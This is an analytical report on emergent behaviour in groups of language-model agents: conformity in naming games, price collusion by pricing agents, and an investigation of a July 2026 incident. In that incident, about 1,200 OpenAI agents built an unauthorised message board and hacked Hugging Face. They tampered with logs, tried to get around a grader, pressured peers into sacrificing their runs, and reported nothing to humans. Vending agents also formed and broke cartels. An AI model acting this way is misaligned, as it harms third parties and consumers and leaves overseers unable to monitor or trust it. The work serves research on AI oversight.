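The exact percentages depend on the prompt. Across five versions of the opening instruction, the curve kept its shape but $\beta$ and $h$ shifted, so a group might get stuck under one wording and recover under another. Larger groups seem no safer, since in tests with 20 to 500 agents $\beta$ stayed about the same or rose with size, while the bias tended to shrink. Mixing models might not help much either, because most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, just as separately trained models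 share errors.

### How far the results apply

Choosing between two words is much simpler than the work companies give to groups of agents, but there is some evidence from richer tasks. Flint and colleagues also let agents justify their choices in a sentence or so. Bias still emerged among neutral members and grew with group size, but they have not yet tested reversal fully. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) studied debates about investments, where models favour technology companies, and debates in which GPT-4 judged answers and favoured its own. In both, the group moved towards a biased consensus over successive rounds, especially when the models' outputs were less random.

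The models tested are also old. The naming-game results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and even the network study of October 2026 reuses the policies of GPT-4o and its contemporaries. The conformity study includes GPT-5 mini, but only at its minimum reasoning setting. Newer models might give less weight to a list of unexplained opinions, which is weak evidence, or they might follow it more closely. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger of two models in the same family usually had a higher $\beta$, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5.

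Apart from the committed or stubborn agents, every group consisted of identical copies. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studied mixed groups in theory, using simple learning agents instead of language models. Each agent had an arbitrary label, A or B, and some agents judged messages partly by the sender's label. Depending on the fraction of these agents and the strength of their prejudice, the group split into camps that matched the labels, split into camps unrelated to them, or reached one of two other states. The behaviour of a mixed group may therefore depend on how common a bias is as well as how strong it is.

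In most of the naming games, the agents were instructed to coordinate. A group whose members earn points for matching will tend to agree on something, so these games are better evidence of which choice wins than of whether agents would converge without being asked to. The conformity experiments offered no reward, but the model had almost no information except a list of other agents' opinions.

"Misalignment" has a special meaning in this research. Flint and colleagues use it to mean a gap between individual and collective preference, which they distinguish from conflict with human values. De Marzo and colleagues define it similarly, as a group holding the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, but they also warn that such a group would deviate from human values. That follows only if the model's original bias was right. Many of their pairs are contested political questions, and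 the choice between "pizza" and "pasta" has no right answer.

### What the three accounts leave out

The simulator account could explain conformity as the continuation of a pattern. The prompt is little more than a list of names, each followed by an opinion, and a predictor given forty lines with the same opinion is likely to repeat it. All five versions of the prompt kept the list, so they don't rule this out. A better test would be to tell the model that the listed agents had answered a different question. If the model is only continuing a pattern, it should still follow the majority. The account is less helpful with the naming game, because it doesn't explain why GPT-4o groups should settle on "his" and Qwen groups on "her".

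On the shard account, $\beta$ and $h$ could be the strengths of two learned influences, one towards agreement and one towards a particular opinion. It would make sense, then, that both shift with the wording of the prompt. But the account does not specify the strength of either influence, and the outcome can depend on it, since a group with $h=0.2$ can get stuck while one with $h=0.3$ recovers. De Marzo and colleagues had to measure the strengths before they could make predictions.

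An optimizer trying to earn points in the naming game should say whatever its partners are likely to say, and the agents mostly do. When its partners have said each word equally often, that goal gives it little guidance, and some other habit has to settle the choice. In Llama 3.1 groups, a bias towards M settles it and decides the outcome, but the optimizer account leaves this bias out. The account also gives no obvious reason for agents to conform when there are no points to earn, unless the model treats other agents' opinions as evidence.

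All three accounts also leave out the size of the group and which members can talk to each other. GPT-4o has one policy for choosing between "she" and "he", but which word a thousand copies usually settle on depends on how many neighbours each copy has.

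## Pricing agents that keep prices high without being told to

In the naming game, both agents in a pair gain by choosing the same word, but sellers have partly conflicting interests. They all earn more when prices are high, yet each can usually earn even more by slightly undercutting the others. Several teams have put language models in charge of competing simulated firms, told each to maximise its own profit, and given them no way to communicate. In many of these markets, prices stayed well above the competitive level.

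### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and collusion

At the *competitive price*, no seller can raise its profit in the current period by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. Many of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which customers choose among similar products or buy nothing. With two sellers, seller $i$ sells

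$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units at price $p_i$, and each unit costs it 1. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each seller earns 22.29 per period if both charge the competitive price, and 33.75 if both charge the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and the other doesn't, the first earns 41.0 and the second 19.7.

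Sellers can keep the price at 1.92 through either of two kinds of collusion. In *agreed collusion*, they promise each other to keep prices up. In *tacit collusion*, they make no agreement, but each keeps its price up because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. The difference matters legally because antitrust law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 until one of them cuts its price, and the competitive price for ever afterwards. If a seller values next period's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this period's, holding the price pays when

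$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;41.0+\frac{22.29\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.39. The same reasoning can support many other prices if the sellers are patient enough. Economists call this result the *folk theorem*.

Researchers usually report outcomes as a *profit index*:

$$I=\frac{\text{observed profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

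For example, if the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and the sellers earn 130, the index is $30/50=0.6$. The index measures how much sellers earn, but not why. Two sellers that each charged twice their cost, whatever the other did, would charge 2.00 in the market above and score 0.96 without any coordination.

### GPT-4 in a market with two sellers

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two instances of GPT-4 each set the price for one firm over 300 periods. In each period, each instance received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, its unit cost, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It didn't receive the demand formula or any information about who set the other firm's price. The researchers also varied the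 currency unit, so that the cost was 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model favoured particular numbers.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Under P1, profits over 21 runs were close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Under P2, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the average profit gives an index of 0.55. P1 agents also answered correctly when the researchers asked them whether lower prices sell more, so the reminder in P2 added no new information.

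The agents' written plans suggest that they avoided price cuts partly because they feared a price war, in which sellers repeatedly undercut each other. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the saved runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and had it set a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038, so deleting the insights can't explain both results. Fear of a price war seems to raise prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

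Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other. When one P1 agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and part of that reduction carried over to later periods. They interpret this as a pattern of rewards and punishments, but the punishment looks too weak to deter undercutting. If the same response held for large cuts, an agent that dropped from 1.92 to 1.65 and stayed there would see its rival settle at about 1.87. The agent that cut its price would then earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75. The agents may react more strongly to large cuts, and an average over ordinary price movements could hide this.

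### Newer models and more sellers

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model several generations newer than GPT-4, at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, which gives an index of 0.43. That is well below GPT-4's result but clearly above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that P1 also led to higher prices than P2 with DeepSeek-V3.1, though the results were again further from monopoly than GPT-4's. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' payoffs brought P1 outcomes close to that level.

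More sellers should make high prices harder to sustain, because each has more customers to gain by cutting its price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two sellers that both aimed for long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. With two sellers, it fell to 10% when one aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to the other's past prices. It was 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one.

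In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets using the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the table, the index and average price come from markets where all four sellers used the same model. The other two columns cover every market that included the model.

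| Model | Average opening price | Profit index | Average final price | Chance of cutting its price after a rival undercuts it (after period 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 0.72 | 2.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | −0.15 | 2.62 | 30% |

GPT-5 nano's index was negative because, in most of its runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because its sellers competed hard. The agents kept moving their prices towards each other's and almost never mentioned cooperation in their notes. Interpreting the index therefore requires looking at the price as well.

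Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, while a market with one seller of each model scored 0.02. In mixed markets, the model that kept prices up was often not the one that profited most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and the lower price gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Other market designs give similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and Lee reports that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much there as pairs of the same model.

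Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but every market in that study used the same prompt and showed the agents the same information. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high, while agents that periodically received a summary of their own results moved towards the competitive price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference. Whether the agent named one price or gave probabilities for several mattered much less. A seller's choice of the software that runs the model can therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

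### Other explanations for high prices

High prices alone are weak evidence of tacit collusion. The different results under prompts P1 and P2 show that the outcome depends on phrases a merchant might choose without much thought, so any single index is a poor measure of how collusive a model is. The problem remains, however, because GPT-4's prices were above the competitive level under both prompts.

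The models may also have learned pricing habits from text. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly 2.50, so copies of either model start at the same high price just because they share a policy. Changing the currency, as Fish and colleagues did, tests whether models favour particular numbers, but not whether they favour particular markups. In Lee's market, where the cost was always 1, four sellers that each charged twice their cost would score 0.99. It is also unclear where the models' tendency to avoid price wars comes from. Fish and colleagues suggest that models might pick up collusive pricing from public documents about antitrust, including papers like their own.

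Third, the agents may never have found the competitive price. Even simple algorithms can get stuck this way. Bichler and colleagues tested one called UCB, which chooses prices using only its own past profits. When two copies competed in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer, prices were still near the maximum after ten million periods. UCB has no representation of a price war, so it could not have kept prices high to avoid one. Something similar may have happened in four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, where prices stayed at the opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit there, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

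Failure to find the competitive price is a less plausible explanation for the high prices set by DeepSeek-R1. Keppo and colleagues found that the model could get within 5% of the competitive price in a one-period market, and that pairs of sellers with short-term goals priced competitively in repeated markets. If the model had been unable to find the competitive price, changing its goal should not have led it to price competitively. The explanation is more plausible for the cheap models that ran with little or no reasoning.

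The best way to tell these explanations apart is to force one seller to cut its price after prices have settled and watch how the other sellers respond.

| Why prices are high | Others' response to the forced cut | After the forced seller raises its price again |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | They cut their prices enough to cancel its gain | They return to the high price |
| Fixed pricing habit | No change | No change |
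| Failure to find the competitive price | They may follow, because they see that lower prices sell more | They have no reason to return to the high price |

According to Lee, Calvano and colleagues (2020) found the first pattern in Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error. For language models, most of the evidence comes from price cuts that happened naturally, and this evidence doesn't fit the pattern well. Claude and Gemini earned the most in Lee's single-model markets, but once prices had settled they were the least likely to respond to being undercut. In one of Bichler and colleagues' tests, a learning algorithm stayed just below a language model's price and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods. The language model kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it.

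It can be sensible for an agent to ignore a rival's small price cut if retaliating would cost more, so these results do not rule out tacit collusion. The agents may also expect retaliation but rarely retaliate themselves. Prices could then stay high because no agent risks cutting them, and customers would pay as much as they would if rivals did retaliate.

### Vending machines whose operators can email each other

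When sellers can write to each other, researchers can look for collusion in their messages as well as their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the version with one business, where the model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models sell at the same location and can exchange emails, goods and money.

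In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they emailed each other under pseudonyms. The Japanese site TechFeed adds that each agent knew its competitors were AIs but not which models they were. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one agreement in which Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, when all three models were buying them for $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

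The agents agreed to collude, then immediately cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up products.

The Arena test had only six runs, which is too few to rank the models. A model that joins more truces also has more chances to break one, and the reported totals don't include how many each model joined. Results from other Claude models show no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Some of this behaviour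 may be due to the prompt, which in earlier tests included an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the final bank balance.

### How the three accounts explain high prices

The optimizer account is more useful here than in the earlier cases because the prompt gives each agent an explicit goal. If the agents do pursue long-run profit, game theory predicts that patience, good information and fewer competitors help keep prices up, and the results of Keppo and colleagues mostly match this prediction. But the goal doesn't determine the price. Bichler and colleagues call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". In the two-seller market, patient sellers could sustain any price from 1.47 to 1.92, so a researcher who knew their goal exactly would still need to know how they settle on a price.

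Copies might both choose the monopoly price for the same reason that selfish copies might share a computing budget, but the experimental results can be explained without this. Fish and colleagues didn't tell their agents that the other firm used the same model, and two different models, Gemini and Claude, also kept prices high together.

On the simulator account, P1 might evoke a cautious manager protecting a profitable business, and P2 a salesperson trying to win customers. A third prompt gives this idea some support. Fish and colleagues changed P2 to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which we might expect to make price cuts more attractive. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the model mentioned price wars in its plans 1.7 times as often. Perhaps any discussion of the future makes the model write more about future consequences. The nearly unchanged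 price is weaker evidence against the optimizer account than it seems, because the prompt didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, and mild discounting leaves $\delta$ well above 0.39.

On the shard account, avoiding price wars could be a learned tendency that seeing a rival's prices activates. Bichler and colleagues found that when agents saw a rival's prices in a full history, 96–99% of their written explanations discussed the rival, but only 3–6% did when those prices were hidden and the history was summarised. This result fits the shard account but was not predicted from it. Both the simulator and shard accounts need experiments to show which prompts and displays lead to cooperative pricing.

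Announcing the final period in advance could help distinguish between the accounts. Lee's agents were told only that the game would last an unknown number of periods. If an agent knows which period is last, it can cut its price then without being punished later, so an agent that maximises its own profit should charge less than a rival it expects to stay at 1.92. A model simulating a cautious manager might well keep the usual price, and so might a model with a learned aversion to price wars, as long as the rival's prices are still shown.

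## The July 2026 message board: how 1,200 agents divided work among themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 instances that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to contact each other. In the pricing and naming experiments, by contrast, researchers decided which agents could see each other's output. The OpenAI instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, assigned each other work and made rules to avoid conflicts. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some tampered with the records of their own actions.

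*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as their report, with a summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

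### The test the agents were taking

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer, but they all installed software through the same internal service, where agents could leave text for others to read.

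About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents had different tasks, budgets and starting times, so even instances of the same model had different contexts from the beginning.

Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's creators didn't intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the programs. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents on the board were not a random sample of those OpenAI launched. Most were stuck, and agents with larger budgets were more likely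 to find the board.

### How the investigators reconstructed the events

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, picked out examples and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

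The investigators say this analysis was often unreliable. One analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and another missed a large amount of data when making a figure. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

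The data included a bit over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public, but the investigators say they noted every case where a redaction mattered to their conclusions. The message counts come mostly from simple text searches, so they are more reliable than the findings about motives or the quality of the coordination.

### From a call for help to a coordinator

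On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same software service, and it left a short message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, and that board never became nearly as popular.

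A large enough test makes a start like this likely even if almost no agent would make the first move. If each of $N$ agents independently starts a board with probability $p$, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

For example, with $p$ at one in 10,000 and 20,000 agents, the probability that at least one agent shows the behaviour is 86%. A tester who ran 100 agents in isolation would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. Once the first message exists, other agents can notice it and reply without having had the idea themselves.

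About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board. It named itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the part in brackets). PHASEONE10841 noted the larger budget, decided that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings. Without the board, the newcomer would have had to repeat this work.

PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July, 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over the periods when it was active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

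PHASEONE[big] sent a tenth of the assignments, which made it one busy organiser among several. Many agents were already working on the projects it then coordinated, and it was not a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face, as other agents took on that role on 11 July. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* therefore overstates how centralised the group was when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm.

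### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents soon began to interfere with each other's work, so they made rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask the others to hold off from some action, or veto a proposal. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 messages of this kind. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner, agent B, wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. B later returned and thanked D.

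The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a higher-stakes plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and none did. Another found that someone had replaced its work despite its request to hold. An agent complained on the board that a group had ignored several requests to pause and was blocking its work.

Personal inboxes show how a convention could spread. By 9 July the board's main list had become very long, and one agent created a separate place for messages addressed to it. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent ran into the same problem and created its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the first. The earliest clear case of copying came several hours later, when an agent looked at a third inbox and decided to follow the convention. Its own inbox eventually held 124 entries. Copies of one model can arrive at the same solution separately, so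 a habit found in many agents didn't necessarily spread from one to another.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody had wanted. The agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages in all. But at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

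These rules change what a theory of the group has to explain. In the naming game, the researchers fixed the interaction rule $R$ before the first encounter. On the message board, the software service limited what agents could post and read, but the agents decided within those limits whom to write to, whose instructions to follow and where to look for replies. Their outputs therefore determined part of $R$.

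### A false belief about grading

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting it. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a second check on whether an agent had used the intended flaw. They thought the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify "poisoned" agents, their term for those that had seen the flag too early.

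From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into projects to get around this second check, which OpenAI had not implemented. The same effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about the grader. OpenAI notes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

The belief was reasonable, since the published version of the test does include the second check. Every copy that read the paper could have made the same mistake by itself, just as models that never interact can make correlated errors. But agents also used the board to pass the belief on as established fact. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the grader was strict, and agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

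The group corrected other false beliefs. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory blamed a shortage of memory. It lost support when other agents reported resets with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little evidence, and others quickly pointed out that it had been wrong. Agents could see resets happen, but an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw its score. More discussion could not have corrected the belief about grading unless someone had found a way to observe the result.

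### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. For example, volunteers tried to shut down the program that their task depended on, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents with little budget left.

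Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the information would save hundreds of others. The agent agreed in its chain of thought, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Another volunteer had to accept what the organiser called "permadeath". During an early experiment with resets, a volunteer's run ended immediately, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

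How much did these agents care about the others? Suppose an agent gives up a chance $p$ of passing its own task, and its experiment is expected to lead to $B$ extra passes for other agents. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to another agent's pass compared with its own. It should volunteer when

$$wB > p .$$

If $B=2$, an agent that puts its own chance of passing at 1% will volunteer with any $w$ above 0.005, while one that puts it at 50% needs a $w$ above 0.25. Recruiters chose agents that seemed unlikely to pass, so their consent is weak evidence of altruism. One agent, which had a very large budget left but believed it was poisoned, reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero" and agreed to end its run.

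Agents with more to lose were more careful. Agent 49903 had invented one type of experiment and planned an ambitious version for the end of its run. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 20% risk of ruining its result and less than a 5% chance of being useful, and cancelled it minutes before submitting.

The false belief about grading made these sacrifices look much smaller than they were. A poisoned agent already had the correct flag and could have passed by submitting it. Volunteers who thought $p$ was close to zero were giving up a nearly certain pass.

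Everyday help is better evidence that the agents valued each other's success. Agents often shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, even though sharing them used some of their budgets. The investigators found only a few explicit trades and didn't notice any free-riding.

### Why agents joined the attack

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. It recorded every reason an agent gave, and most gave more than one.

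| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that a task depended on | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

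For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, which is further evidence against the idea that a boss directed subordinates. The figure of 21 for helping peers may understate group loyalty, because information about the scorer would have helped everyone on the board. The figures are also rough, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and the reasons in a chain of thought may not be the real causes of what a model does.

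Agents joined the attack quickly, and over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started took part. This looks like the conformity in the opinion experiments, and one agent gave its peers' participation as part of its reason for continuing. But the rush began after an agent posted news of a breakthrough, which gave agents a reason to change plans regardless of what others did. To separate the two causes, a researcher could show some agents only the news and others the news plus signs that many agents had already joined.

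### Few refusals and no alarms

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and another that refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use access it should not have had. OpenAI quotes others that walked away from the board, and says that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of refusals.

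The agents' objections were also inconsistent. One agent asked the board for consent to send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, using an email account it had found on a compromised system. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied, although both were generally engaged in hacking at the time.

An agent could also drop an objection because another agent gave it permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its next step would cause unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other had no authority to give it.

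No agent seems to have told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to do it because they had no user to write to, and they didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

If 1,200 agents had decided independently and none had reported a problem, we could be fairly confident that each had less than a 0.25% chance of reporting one. But copies of a model don't decide independently the way 1,200 employees might. If the model's policy makes reporting very unlikely in this kind of situation, running more copies does little to raise the chance that any of them will report. The result might be different if agents had an obvious way to report problems.

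### How much one model's training explains

Much of the agents' behaviour can be explained without reference to the group. Many agents had the same type of impossible task and the same reason to look for a way around it. Two copies of a model in the same position will often do the same thing, whether or not they communicate.

Training may also have taught the model to look for collaborators. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels and training had reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Part of the model's training took place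 while an earlier message board existed.

OpenAI believes that the improvised channels started as a generalisation from its multi-agent training. This is plausible, but the evidence is a trend within one training run, with no comparison model trained without multi-agent training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question, although one researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that he was "not so surprised" that the agents worked together, because agent collaboration is a trend in the industry.

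The behaviour kept recurring, which is better evidence that it comes from the models. Agents began leaving notes for each other in May, and they were using a board in late June. OpenAI wiped that board on 6 July while repairing the software service, and two days later agents had set up two new ones. This pattern suggests that these models will often start a board if they have difficult tasks and a shared place to write.

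The model's training doesn't explain why the second board of 8 July became popular and the first did not, or why some copies became organisers while others took orders. It also doesn't determine how dangerous the model is in other settings. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

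### When identical agents specialise

Identical agents have difficulty dividing up work if they are all in the same situation. Suppose $n$ copies each choose one of $m$ jobs without knowing what the others have chosen. If the model's policy picks job $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, the expected number of jobs that at least one copy takes on is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-\pi_j)^n\right].$$

If ten copies choose independently and evenly among ten jobs, they cover 6.5 different jobs on average. If each copy picks one favourite job half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, the average falls to 4.9. If every copy always picks the favourite, they all do the same job. But if they choose in turn and can see which jobs are already claimed, they can cover all ten.

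Agents could claim jobs on the message board. They started with different tasks and budgets, which gave them different reasons to choose one job over another. Most kept the same name, often based on their task, so the others could remember who was doing what. Copies of a model can divide work this way without differing in ability or character.

Controlled experiments support the idea that copies need something to set them apart. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents guess numbers that should add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't message each other and received only minimal feedback about the group's result. With plain instructions, their choices showed little coordination. When Riedl gave each agent a different persona, they developed stable differences. When the instructions also told them to consider what the others might do,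 their choices began to complement each other.

The agents on the message board had rough equivalents of the personas and instructions in Riedl's experiment. Their names and tasks distinguished them, and their chains of thought often discussed what other agents were doing. But Riedl assigned the personas and instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would develop them by themselves. No one varied these conditions on the message board, so we can't tell which of them mattered there.

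Specialisation doesn't always make a group more effective. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On a financial task that could be split into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Searching a large computer system for weaknesses is more like the financial task, since many agents can follow separate leads.

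Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the agents' coordination on the message board helped and how much was a distraction. They think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. A lone agent couldn't have completed some of the experiments, because its run would have ended before the results arrived. But in the period they studied, the group never found a general method for fooling the grader.

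### What the three accounts explain

If the simulator account is right, the board's style should shape what agents write next. A new arrival found hundreds of urgent messages about teams, owners and sacrifices, which read like the records of a hacking group. Many agents did pick a "lane" and join in without much deliberation. The account also helps explain the large effect of ChatGPT's normal instructions, which would make the usual Assistant character more likely. But it doesn't explain why the first agent asked for help when the board had no messages to imitate, or why agent 49903 weighed the risks and withdrew, when a character in a story about a heroic group might have continued.

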